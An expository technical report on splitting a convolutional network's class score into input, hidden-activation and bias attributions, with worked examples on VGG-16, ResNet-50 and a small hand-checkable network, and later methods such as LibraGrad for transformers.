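# Attributing a convolutional network's class score to hidden activations and biases, and choosing which layer to explain

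## Class scores, gradients and heatmaps in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. Networks trained on the ImageNet challenge, a large collection of labelled photographs, return a thousand numbers, and the class with the largest number is the prediction. Attribution means dividing one of these numbers among the parts of the computation that produced it. The parts are usually pixels, and the result is a heatmap over the photograph, with the regions that raised the number for "gazelle" in one colour and the regions that lowered it in another. Attribution can also divide the number among the units inside the network. A deep network has many layers of units, and each layer yields a different heatmap.

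### From pixels to scores

A convolutional network stores its intermediate results as stacks of grids. Each grid is a channel, each cell is a position, and the number in one cell of one channel is the activation of a unit. The photograph itself is a stack of three grids, for red, green and blue. The layers between the photograph and the scores are the hidden layers. In a convolutional layer the value of a unit comes from a small window of the layer below, typically 3×3 positions across all channels:

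$$z_{ij\phi}=b_\phi+\sum_{u,v,\psi} w_{uv\psi\phi}\,x_{i+u,\,j+v,\,\psi}$$

Here $i,j$ is the position and $\phi$ the channel, while $u,v$ run over the window and $\psi$ over the channels of the layer below. The weights $w$ are the same at every position, so a channel responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. The constant $b_\phi$, the bias, is also the same everywhere, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) write it as a single number repeated at every position in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. A layer with 64 channels on a 224×224 grid has only 64 biases, but the network adds them in about 3.2 million places, and their effect on the final score can differ from place to place.

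The rectified linear unit (ReLU) follows the convolution and computes $\max(z,0)$, which replaces negative values with zero. For a given photograph, each unit is either on and passes its value along unchanged, or off and outputs zero. With the pattern of on and off units fixed, the network is a linear function plus constants, and the exact decompositions of a score all depend on this. Pooling layers shrink the grids without adding constants. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, usually 2×2, which halves the height and width. Global average pooling replaces each whole grid with its mean.

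Batch normalisation does add one, less visibly. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. During training it subtracts the mean of a channel over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds a learned number $\beta$. Once training ends, fixed averages over the training data take the place of the batch statistics, and the operation becomes

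$$y=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}}\,x+\left(\beta-\frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The bracket does not depend on the photograph. It is a bias under another name, one per channel. The convolution's own bias becomes redundant, since the subtraction of the mean cancels it, so a network can have no parameter labelled "bias" in its convolutional layers and still add a constant in every channel.

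The last component is the skip connection described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). A block of two or three convolutional layers computes a function $F(x)$ of its input. The network then adds the input back to get $F(x)+x$ and applies a ReLU to the sum. If $F(x)$ and $x$ differ in size, a 1×1 convolution first adjusts $x$ to match. Addition is linear, so the argument about fixed on-off patterns still holds with skip connections.

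This report uses two networks as examples throughout. VGG-16, from *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), is a plain stack of thirteen 3×3 convolutional layers, interspersed with five max-pooling layers and followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit has a weight for every output of the previous layer. It has biases but no batch normalisation. ResNet-50, from He and colleagues, has a 7×7 convolution and a max-pooling layer, followed by sixteen blocks with skip connections, global average pooling and one fully connected layer. Each block has three convolutions (1×1, 3×3, 1×1), and batch normalisation follows every convolution in the network. Both networks take a 224×224 photograph as input.

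| Grid size | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 2 convolutional layers, 64 channels | photograph only |
| 112×112 | 2 convolutional layers, 128 channels | 1 convolutional layer, 64 channels |
| 56×56 | 3 convolutional layers, 256 channels | 3 blocks, 256 channels |
| 28×28 | 3 convolutional layers, 512 channels | 4 blocks, 512 channels |
| 14×14 | 3 convolutional layers, 512 channels | 6 blocks, 1,024 channels |
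| 7×7 | output of the last pooling, 512 channels | 3 blocks, 2,048 channels |

A heatmap from the last convolutional layer thus has 196 cells in VGG-16 and 49 in ResNet-50. When the heatmap is stretched over the photograph, each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide in VGG-16 and 32 pixels wide in ResNet-50, but the unit behind the cell depends on a much larger area. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that two stacked 3×3 convolutions have an effective window of 5×5 and three have one of 7×7. The same calculation, continued through the pooling layers, gives a unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 a window of 196×196 pixels, which near the centre covers about three quarters of the picture. The location of a bright cell in a late heatmap is therefore only a rough guide to which pixels mattered.

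### The class score

The final layer gives each class $c$ a number $f_c$, the class score, also called the logit. To turn scores into probabilities, the network applies the softmax:

$$P_c=\frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

It may seem odd to explain the score when the probability is what a user sees. One reason is that the gradient of the probability, which measures how the probability changes with small changes in the input, fades exactly when the classifier is sure:

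$$\nabla P_c=P_c\Big(\nabla f_c-\sum_j P_j\,\nabla f_j\Big)$$

As $P_c$ approaches 1, the sum approaches $\nabla f_c$ and the bracket goes to zero. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) explains probabilities and encounters this problem. At the centre of a cluster of data, where the probability peaks, its explanation is the zero vector. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives another reason for preferring scores. When generating artificial images that maximise a class, an optimiser can raise $P_c$ just by lowering the scores of the other classes. The softmax also breaks the linearity that exact decompositions depend on.

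Explaining the class score before the softmax can give a large attribution to a part of the picture that had no influence on the decision. If some part adds five points to all thousand scores, it gets a large attribution for "gazelle", but the softmax output is unchanged because every score rises by the same amount. The same tools can decompose the difference between two scores to explain why a network scored gazelle above impala.

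### Gradients and gradient times input

The gradient of the class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel value changes, with everything else held fixed. Back-propagation computes this gradient for all pixels in one backward pass. As Simonyan and colleagues explain, the gradient passes back through a convolution using the same weights, through a ReLU only where the unit was active, and through max-pooling only to the position that held the maximum. The same pass also computes the gradient for every hidden unit, so attributions at hidden layers need little extra computation.

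The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel measures how sensitive the score is to that pixel, and these gradients do not generally add up to the score. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) describes the simplest case, a linear classifier of handwritten digits trained with all biases set to zero. Its score for digit $c$ is $f_c=\sum_k w_{ck}x_k$, where $x_k$ is the value of pixel $k$. The gradient with respect to pixel $k$ is the weight $w_{ck}$, which is the same for every image. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel value gives the terms of the sum, $a_{ck}=w_{ck}x_k$, which add up to $f_c$. For example, if three pixels have values 1, 0.5 and 0 and weights 2, −1 and 4, the products are 2, −0.5 and 0, which sum to the score of 1.5, while the gradients sum to 5. In the paper's heatmaps, nearly all the pixels of a handwritten 3 raise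 the score for 3, while most pixels of a 6 lower the score for 1.

The same holds for a deep ReLU network without biases. Multiply every pixel by a positive number $k$: every unit's value grows by the factor $k$, no unit switches on or off, and so $f_c(kx)=k\,f_c(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ at $k=1$ gives

$$\sum_k x_k\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_k}=f_c(x)$$

with the sum running over all pixel values. Srinivas and Fleuret state this as a proposition, and then extend it to networks with biases, where the products over pixels leave a remainder that belongs to the biases.

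Gradient times input gives no attribution to a pixel whose value is zero. In the toy example, the third pixel gets none even though it has the largest weight. This seems harmless for digit images, where zero is empty background, but it can be a problem for VGG-16, which receives its pixels after the mean colour of the training set has been subtracted. A patch of exactly that mean colour becomes zero and gets no attribution at the input, even when the score is very sensitive to it.

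### Completeness, and two kinds of map

An attribution method is complete if its attributions sum exactly to the quantity being explained. Completeness to the score requires $\sum_k a_{ck}(x)=f_c(x)$, while completeness relative to a baseline requires the attributions to sum to $f_c(x)-f_c(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is a reference input such as a black image. Grabska-Barwińska notes that completeness to the score is the stronger condition, because subtracting the attributions at $x_0$ from those at $x$ gives attributions that are complete relative to the baseline. The converse holds only if the baseline's score is zero, as it is for an all-zero image in a network without biases.

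Attribution methods adopted baselines to handle regions where the function is flat. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function $f(x)=1-\max(1-x,0)$ at $x=2$. The output is 1, but the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives the input no credit. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled. With a baseline of 0, it gives the input the full credit of 1. However, its result depends on the regions the line passes through. In another of their examples, $f=3x_1+x_2$ whenever both inputs are above 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns 10 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$ at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), reversing their order of importance although the local rule is the same. Gradient times input gives $x_1$ three times the credit of $x_2$ at both points. Both methods are complete in this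 example, since their attributions sum to the output at each point.

Completeness alone is therefore a weak test of an attribution method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that it gives only one equation for as many unknowns as there are input features, so infinitely many attributions satisfy it. A method that assigned the whole score to the top left pixel would pass. A better reason to use gradient times input in a ReLU network is that its products are actual terms of the computation.

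Displaying attributions as an image requires further choices. Grabska-Barwińska distinguishes signed attribution maps, which might show regions that add to the class score in red and regions that subtract from it in blue, from unsigned saliency maps, which show only how much each region matters. Usage elsewhere is looser; Srinivas and Fleuret call both kinds saliency maps. Taking absolute values turns an attribution map into a saliency map, but the signs can't then be recovered. The result also depends on whether the colour channels are combined before or after taking absolute values. For a colour photograph, Grabska-Barwińska sums the signed attributions over red, green and blue, so +3 in red and −3 in green cancel. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute gradient among the three colours, which avoids cancellation.

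### How attention moved inward

The early methods explained a classifier's output in terms of its input. Baehrens and colleagues demonstrated gradients of class probabilities on 16×16-pixel digits, and four years later Simonyan and colleagues applied gradients of class scores to ImageNet networks. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. They also examined hidden channels, but to find which inputs activate them rather than to divide up a class score. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues proposed class activation maps, which explain the score using a hidden layer. Each map is a weighted sum of the grids in the last convolutional layer, and Grad-CAM soon extended the idea to networks without global pooling. Biases received little attention until 2019, when Srinivas and Fleuret observed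 that a linear model with $D$ inputs has $D+1$ parameters, so a map with one number per input has no place for the bias. They proposed giving biases their own attributions.

It is not obvious which layer to explain, and each choice loses something. A map at the input of ResNet-50 has 50,176 positions, but the products there may sum to a value far from $f_c$, because every bias in the network lies between the input and the score. At the last convolutional layer, the sum leaves out only the class's own bias, but the map has just 49 cells.

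## How a class score is split at any layer

A network's class score equals the sum of gradient times input over the pixels, plus the contributions of the biases. At any hidden layer, the score equals the contributions of that layer's units plus those of every bias in later layers, up to rounding error. Srinivas and Fleuret proved this for the input image, and Grabska-Barwińska extended it to hidden layers a year later. Chen, Saporta and colleagues (2019) derived the same split in a different way in *Delving Deep into Interpreting Neural Nets with Piece-Wise Affine Representation*.

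### The last two layers

We number the layers from 1 to $L$, so layer 0 is the photograph and layer $L$ holds the class scores. Unit $k$ in layer $l$ has bias $b^l_k$ and activation $h^l_k$ after the ReLU, and $w^l_{kk'}$ is the weight that connects unit $k'$ in layer $l-1$ to unit $k$ in layer $l$. The argument also holds for convolutional layers, where $k$ runs over all positions and channels, most of the weights are zero, and the others repeat from position to position.

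The score of class $c$ is

$$f_c=\sum_k w^L_{ck}\,h^{L-1}_k+b^L_c$$

The gradient of $f_c$ with respect to $h^{L-1}_k$ is the weight $w^L_{ck}$, so every term in the sum is an activation times a gradient, and the only other part of the score is the bias of class $c$.

To move one layer down, replace each activation by the expression that produced it. For an active unit, meaning one with a positive value before the ReLU, this is $\sum_{k'}w^{L-1}_{kk'}h^{L-2}_{k'}+b^{L-1}_k$. An inactive unit has an activation of zero and drops out. With $K_+$ for the set of active units in layer $L-1$,

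$$f_c=\sum_{k'}\Big(\sum_{k\in K_+}w^L_{ck}\,w^{L-1}_{kk'}\Big)h^{L-2}_{k'}+\sum_{k\in K_+}w^L_{ck}\,b^{L-1}_k+b^L_c$$

The bracket multiplies the weights along each route from unit $k'$ to the class score and adds up the products, leaving out routes through inactive units. This sum is the gradient of the score with respect to $h^{L-2}_{k'}$. Similarly, the gradient of the score with respect to the bias of unit $k$ is $w^L_{ck}$ if the unit is active and zero otherwise. So the score is again a sum of values times gradients, now including the biases of two layers.

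### The general identity

Grabska-Barwińska continues the substitution down to the photograph, which produces long products of weights. Comparing two neighbouring layers gives a shorter proof. Call an activation times its gradient the hidden activity attribution of the unit, and a bias times its gradient a bias attribution. Their sums over a whole layer are the activity total and the bias total:

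$$A^{h,l}=\sum_k h^l_k\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial h^l_k},\qquad A^{b,l}=\sum_k b^l_k\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial b^l_k}$$

Each value in the heatmap is the sum of the attributions over all channels at one position. These values add up to the total attribution.

Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, write the ReLU as a multiplication by one or zero. Let $d^l_k$ be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Then

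$$h^l_k=d^l_k\Big(\sum_{k'}w^l_{kk'}\,h^{l-1}_{k'}+b^l_k\Big)$$

Multiply both sides by $\partial f_c/\partial h^l_k$ and sum over the layer. The left side becomes $A^{h,l}$. The right side becomes

$$\sum_{k'}h^{l-1}_{k'}\Big(\sum_k\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial h^l_k}\,d^l_k\,w^l_{kk'}\Big)+\sum_k b^l_k\,d^l_k\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial h^l_k}$$

By the chain rule, the bracket is $\partial f_c/\partial h^{l-1}_{k'}$, and $d^l_k\,\partial f_c/\partial h^l_k$ is the gradient with respect to the bias. Therefore

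$$A^{h,l}=A^{h,l-1}+A^{b,l}$$

At the top of the network $A^{h,L}=f_c$, since the gradient of the score with respect to itself is 1. Applying the step repeatedly from layer $L$ down to layer $l+1$ gives

$$f_c=A^{h,l}+A^{b,l+1}+\dots+A^{b,L}$$

The layer $l$ can be anything from 0 to $L$, so there are $L+1$ exact splits. At $l=L$ the identity is trivial, because the score simply equals itself. At $l=0$ it is the full-gradient decomposition of Srinivas and Fleuret, which splits the score between the input pixels and all the biases in the network. The activity totals of neighbouring layers differ by exactly the total contribution of the biases added between them. If the activity total rises from 3 to 6, those biases contributed 3.

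Srinivas and Fleuret's proof treats each bias as a weight on an extra input that is always 1. The network then has no biases, so the scaling argument for bias-free networks applies, and the products of each input, real or artificial, with its gradient sum to the score. Chen and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. The part of the network above a hidden layer does the same to that layer's activations, so the split holds there too. They compute the constant as the score minus the activity total. This requires no bias gradients, and repeating it at every layer recovers all the bias totals, but it does not show where in the image the biases acted.

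Chen and colleagues exclude inputs on the border between two regions, where some unit has a value of exactly zero before its ReLU. The layer-by-layer proof does not need this exclusion, because the activation of such a unit is zero whether $d$ is 0 or 1. The sums are correct under either convention, provided the backward pass uses the same one throughout.

### One backward pass

Computing every term takes one forward pass for the activations and one backward pass for the gradients, followed by multiplication and addition. The biases need no further pass, because the gradient with respect to a bias at a given position equals the gradient with respect to the unit's value before the ReLU there. Explaining a different class requires a new backward pass from that class's score.

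A convolution uses the same bias at every position of a channel, so training software normally returns one gradient per bias, summed over positions. Multiplying that gradient by the bias gives the bias's correct total contribution but no heatmap. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore take the grid of gradients before the ReLU and multiply each entry by the bias.

### A network small enough to check by hand

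Take a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and a single score:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+0.5),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

$$g_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1-h_2+1),\quad g_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1+h_2-1)$$

$$f=3g_1+g_2-1$$

For the input (2, 1), the forward pass gives $h_1=1.5$, $h_2=2$ and $g_1=2$. The value of $g_2$ before its ReLU is −0.5, so $g_2=0$. The score is $f=3\times2+0-1=5$.

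The backward pass starts with the weights 3 and 1 on $g_1$ and $g_2$. Since $g_2$ is off, only $g_1$ passes a gradient further down. The gradient is $3\times2=6$ for $h_1$ and $3\times(-1)=-3$ for $h_2$. Both units are on, so the gradient is $6-3=3$ for $x_1$ and $-6-3=-9$ for $x_2$.

| Quantity | Value | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | −9 | −9 |
| $h_1$ | 1.5 | 6 | 9 |
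| $h_2$ | 2 | −3 | −6 |
| $g_1$ | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| $g_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bias of $h_1$ | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| bias of $h_2$ | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| bias of $g_1$ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| bias of $g_2$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| bias of $f$ | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The activity totals are −3 at the input, 3 in the first hidden layer and 6 in the last. The bias totals are 6, 3 and −1.

| Split at | Activity total | Later bias totals | Sum |
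|---|---|---|---|
| input ($l=0$) | −3 | 6 + 3 − 1 | 5 |
| first hidden layer ($l=1$) | 3 | 3 − 1 | 5 |
| last hidden layer ($l=2$) | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| score ($l=3$) | 5 | none | 5 |

The two inputs together lower the class score, but the biases raise it by more, giving a total of 5. The bias of $h_2$ is negative but adds 3 to the score, because it reduces the activation of a unit that lowers the score. The bias of $g_2$ is assigned a contribution of zero, even though without it $g_2$ would be active and the score would be 5.5.

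With this pattern of active units, the network computes $f=3x_1-9x_2+8$, where the 8 is the sum of the three bias totals. The formula holds until the pattern changes. If $x_1$ stays at 2 and $x_2$ rises, $g_2$ switches on at $x_2=1.25$, where the score is 2.75. The score does not jump there, but its parts do. The input total goes from −5.25 to −2.75, and the bias totals go from 6, 3 and −1 to 4.5, 2 and −1. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that bias attributions stay constant inside a region, so they change only at such borders. Two almost identical photographs can therefore have noticeably different splits, even though both splits are exact.

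### The gazelle in VGG-16

Grabska-Barwińska illustrates the identity with a photograph of a gazelle, for which VGG-16 gives the class "gazelle" a score of 23.7. Here $L=16$, so there are seventeen ways to write the score as a sum. She marks the one at layer 6:

$$23.7=A^{h,6}+A^{b,7}+A^{b,8}+\dots+A^{b,16}$$

Layer 6 is the second of the three convolutional layers on the 56×56 grid, so its heatmap divides the activity total among 3,136 cells. The other ten terms are the bias totals of seven convolutional and three fully connected layers. A split at layer 2 would give a heatmap with the same resolution as the photograph, but with fourteen bias totals. At layer 13, only the bias totals of the three fully connected layers remain, but the heatmap is just 14×14.

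Fully connected layers have no spatial positions, so the contributions of their biases cannot appear on a heatmap. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge this gap in their own maps. In the convolutional layers, the heatmaps for both activities and biases concentrate on the animal, except for the bias map of layer 13, which is strongest around the edges of the picture.

### Which convolutional networks satisfy it

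The proof requires that, for a given photograph, everything above the chosen layer acts as a linear function plus constants. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) turns this into rules for combining operations. The sum is preserved by any operation that is linear plus a constant near its input, by a chain of such operations, and by the addition of two branches that each preserve it.

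Average pooling is a convolution with fixed weights, and max-pooling copies the largest activation in each window for a given image. Since neither adds a constant, the share of the class score attributed to activations is the same before and after a pooling layer, although the heatmap becomes coarser.

The identity also holds with batch normalisation at test time, as long as the bias terms include the constant that the normalisation adds, which Grabska-Barwińska calls the effective bias: $b_{\mathrm{eff}}=\beta-\gamma\,\mathrm{E}[x]/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}$. If the preceding convolution has a bias $b$, the normalisation rescales it, and the two layers together add $b_{\mathrm{eff}}+\gamma b/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}$. For example, if $\gamma=2$, $\beta=0.5$, the stored mean is 3 and the square root is 4, the normalisation multiplies its input by 0.5 and adds $0.5-1.5=-1$. A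 program that collects only the learned offset $\beta$ would record a bias of +0.5, which has the wrong sign. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the constants arising from stored averages are often much larger than the parameters labelled as biases. The network must be in test mode for the identity to hold, because the batch statistics used in training depend on the photograph itself.

The addition in a skip connection preserves the sum, but the terms at a chosen layer give the full score only if every path from the photograph to the score passes through that layer. Consider a block with input $x=2$, one hidden unit $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)=1$, output $y=2u+x=4$ and score $f=3y-1=11$. At the block's output, activation times gradient is $4\times3=12$, and adding the last bias, −1, gives 11. At the input, the gradient is 9, so the product is $2\times9=18$, and the biases contribute −6 and −1,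 which again gives 11. At the hidden unit, the gradient is 6, so the product is $1\times6=6$, and adding the last bias gives only 5. The missing 6 comes from the skip connection, which carries the value 2 with a gradient of 3. Adding this term restores the full score, but the heatmap then combines two layers.

In ResNet-50, the safe places to cut are the input photograph, the output of the initial convolution or its pooling layer, and the outputs of the sixteen blocks. Grabska-Barwińska numbers her ResNet-50 heatmaps from 0 to 17, which fits this count. The bias total between two neighbouring cuts includes the biases from all the batch normalisations inside a block, including the one on the skip path where a 1×1 convolution adjusts the size. In any network with parallel branches, a cut has to go through all of them.

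Some newer convolutional networks replace the ReLU with a smooth curve, such as GELU or SiLU, which multiplies a value by a gate between 0 and 1. SiLU computes $z$ times $1/(1+e^{-z})$. For $z=1$ the output is 0.731, but the slope is 0.928, so gradient times input overshoots by 0.197. Srinivas and Fleuret enter the difference as an implicit bias,

$$b_\sigma=\sigma(z)-z\,\sigma'(z)$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. Here $b_\sigma=-0.197$. For a ReLU it is zero.

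Adding the implicit bias restores the total only because it is defined as whatever the gradient leaves unexplained. Unlike an ordinary bias, which is a fixed number stored in the network, an implicit bias changes with the photograph and the position. With smooth activations, implicit biases tend to be small because the gate is nearly 0 or nearly 1 for most large values. Other operations leave much larger remainders, and the implicit bias is then no longer a useful part of an explanation.

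### Attention, gating and layer normalisation

Vision transformers contain several such operations. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches and represents each as a vector, called a token. Its attention layers compute a query, a key and a value from each token. The match between one token's query and another's key determines a weight, and a softmax makes the weights sum to 1. The output for a token is the weighted average of the values. Both the weights and the values depend on the photograph, so the output is a product of two varying quantities.

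When a model multiplies its inputs, gradient times input can add up to more than the score. Chen and colleagues give a toy classifier with the score $f=x_1x_2$, which is 2 for the input (0.1, 20). The gradients are 20 and 0.1, and Chen and colleagues use the example to argue that gradients alone rank inputs badly. Gradient times input gives each input 2, for a total of 4, which is twice the score. Mehri and colleagues prove that this doubling occurs for any product of two functions whose attributions each sum to the function's own output. Some transformers contain such a product in a component called SwiGLU, which multiplies the outputs of two parallel branches.

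The factor of two arises because multiplying both inputs by $k$ multiplies their product $f$ by $k^2$. The derivative with respect to $k$ at $k=1$ equals the sum of each input times its gradient, which is $2f$ for the product. The output of a bias-free ReLU network grows only by $k$, so the sum is $f$. A ratio of two quantities that both grow by $k$ doesn't change, so the sum is zero.

Layer normalisation is such a ratio. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, computed afresh for each token, so the tokens (3, 1) and (6, 2) both become (1, −1). If every path to the score runs through a layer normalisation, the activity total just before it is zero, apart from the effect of a small constant in the denominator. Many vision transformers have a layer normalisation immediately before the classification layer. Treating the shortfall as an implicit bias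 would put the normalisation's whole output into the bias column and leave nothing for the patches.

Integrated gradients has the same problem. All points on the line from a zero baseline to a token are scaled copies of that token, so layer normalisation gives them practically the same output, except in a tiny interval next to zero where the change happens. Mehri and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of steps, the computed attribution of a layer normalisation goes to zero as the constant in the normalisation's denominator goes to zero.

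### LibraGrad

LibraGrad, the method of Mehri and colleagues, changes how gradients pass back through the troublesome operations, mostly by treating one factor as a constant. It doesn't change the forward pass, so the scores and predictions stay the same.

| Operation | What goes wrong | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Weights and values both vary with the photograph | Hold the weights constant and send the gradient through the values only |
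| GELU and SiLU | The gate varies with its input | Hold the gate constant |
| SwiGLU | The sum doubles | Halve the gradient in each branch |
| Layer normalisation | The sum vanishes | Hold the standard deviation constant |

In the SiLU example, multiplying the constant gate of 0.731 by the input of 1 gives the output, 0.731. In the product example, halving the gradients assigns a contribution of 1 to each input, for a total of 2. With all operations changed this way, the whole transformer satisfies the same identity as a ReLU network.

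To check this, Mehri and colleagues measured the absolute difference between the predicted class's score and the sum of its attributions on 100 ImageNet photographs and seven transformers. The full-gradient decomposition with ordinary gradients had an average error of 11.0, ranging from 6.7 to 19.8 across models. With LibraGrad, the error was 0.0 on all seven. Gradient times input, without biases, had an average error of 8.3, so adding the bias attributions increased the average error in these networks. The error was 6.2 for integrated gradients with 50 steps and 13.6 for AttnLRP, a variant of relevance propagation designed for transformers.

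A zero error confirms that the algebra and the code are correct, and Mehri and colleagues call it a sanity check. Better evidence that the changes matter comes from removing patches in the order an attribution method ranks them and recording how fast the classifier loses accuracy. They applied this test to FullGrad+, which adds the attributions of all layers and all biases, so the total no longer equals the score. LibraGrad raised FullGrad+'s average result over the seven models from 40.6 to 64.2, where a higher number means a faster loss of accuracy. A random order scored 25.4.

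On one of the models, EVA2-S, they also removed the changes one at a time. The complete method scored 71.7. The score fell to 49.9 without the change to layer normalisation, close to the 48.0 of ordinary gradients. It was 65.2 without the change to attention and 67.0 without the halving in SwiGLU. Restoring the ordinary gradient of the smooth activations (71.6) or leaving out every bias attribution (71.5) made almost no difference. The change to layer normalisation clearly matters most in that model, but the changes interact. Removing both the attention and normalisation changes gave 61.2, a better score than removing the normalisation change alone.

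LibraGrad's improvement has rare exceptions in Mehri and colleagues' tables, so their description of it as universal is a little too strong. On a set of medical X-rays, the score for gradient times input fell from 25.5 to 21.6 with LibraGrad. In a comparison with hand-drawn object outlines, the score for a variant of Grad-CAM fell from 60.3 to 46.7 on the largest DeiT3 model.

The repaired attributions are also harder to interpret. In a ReLU network, the ordinary gradient determines the split, but in a product, any division of the credit that adds up to 1 restores the sum. LibraGrad gives each branch half, but giving everything to one branch would also restore it. Holding the attention weights constant gives patches no credit for determining those weights, so if a patch matters because it directs attention to another patch, the other patch receives the attribution. The altered gradient also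 no longer measures how the score responds to a small change in the photograph.

### Later work on transformers

Researchers still disagree about how to handle the attention weights. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) freezes layer normalisation in the backward pass, as LibraGrad does, but keeps a gradient through the softmax and rescales it. It does this because removing one important attention weight can leave the output unchanged when others compensate, and an ordinary gradient then makes all of them look irrelevant. The method approximates the gradient that would result from disturbing several attention scores together.

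In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) arrive at much the same constants as LibraGrad, but their aim is stability. They write each transformer layer as an input-dependent matrix applied to the input, plus a bias. The layer's derivative then has two parts, the matrix and a term for the change in the matrix. They keep the matrix and drop the other term because, they argue, it reacts erratically to tiny changes in the picture. For SiLU at $z=1$, the slope of 0.928 is the sum of 0.731 from the gate and 0.197 from the change in the gate. Srinivas and Fleuret keep the 0.197 in the gradient and cancel it with an implicit bias. DAVE and LibraGrad remove it from the gradient, so they need no implicit bias.

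DAVE then averages the matrix over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the photograph to suppress grid patterns caused by the patches. Because the matrix is now an average over these copies, its products with the original pixels need not sum to the original score. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which derives attributions from game theory, adopts DAVE's constant gates and normalisation for a standard vision transformer and also blocks the gradient through queries and keys.

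Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, study transformers that merge tokens from stage to stage and so, like convolutional networks, have coarser grids in deeper layers. They sort all operations into linear maps, products of two varying quantities, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements, and give each type one backward rule. At every stage, their program multiplies activations by the modified gradients and records the sum as a fraction of the class score, which checks the implementation at each stage. Without such rules, the sum in five of these networks either fell to zero deep in the network or grew to several times its correct size. The faulty heatmaps still located the object well, because a map that sums to zero still has a brightest point, so a localisation test alone would have missed the error.

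HiLRP's sums match the class score less closely than LibraGrad's, partly because HiLRP does not redistribute the contributions of biases. In an ablation, its attention rule retained 0.82 of the score, where 1 would be exact, compared with 0.29 for the AttnLRP rule it replaced. Some convolutional-transformer hybrids, such as MobileViT, contain normalisations that HiLRP's four rules do not yet cover.

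## What the bias terms carry

In the small example network, the two inputs together contributed −3 to a score of 5, and the biases contributed 8. A heatmap of the inputs alone would show net evidence against a class that the network scored well above zero. Srinivas and Fleuret regard this as a general problem and offer a proof that no heatmap over the inputs can avoid it.

### One number too few

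Within one linear region of its input space, a ReLU network computes $w\cdot x+b$, with $w$ and $b$ fixed. Srinivas and Fleuret call a saliency map weakly dependent on the input if, within each region, it depends only on $w$ and $b$. The gradient meets this definition, but gradient times input doesn't because the input varies within a region.

Their definition of completeness is looser than the usual one, which requires a sum. A map $S(x)$ is complete in their sense if one function $\phi$ recovers the class score from the map and the input together,

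$$\phi(S(x),x)=f(x)$$

for every network $f$ and every input $x$. Attributions that add up to the score pass, with addition as $\phi$. A second version recovers the difference $f(x)-f(x_0)$ from the maps of the input and of a baseline.

Their theorem is that no map with one number per input can satisfy both completeness and weak dependence. With $D$ inputs, weak dependence means that the map inside a region depends only on $w$ and $b$, which together contain $D+1$ numbers. The map has only $D$, so two different linear functions must share a map. By completeness, $\phi$ computes the score from the map and the input, so the two functions would have to be equal throughout the region, which is impossible. For example, with a single pixel, $2x+1$ and $2x+3$ both have the gradient 2, so no formula can recover the score from the gradient and $x$ alone.

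The counting argument holds for maps that vary continuously with the weights. It can fail for discontinuous maps, which could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, but such maps would not be useful to look at. A NeurIPS reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper pointed out another gap, that every map is complete if $\phi$ can be $f$ itself. The published definition prevents this by requiring the same $\phi$ for all networks.

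Srinivas and Fleuret list exceptions to the proof. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient is constant within a region and its product with the input equals the score, so the gradient satisfies both completeness and weak dependence. A map can also be complete relative to a baseline if the baseline lies in the same region as the input. Otherwise, a map cannot have both properties. Plain gradients lack completeness, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a reference input through the network, lack weak dependence.

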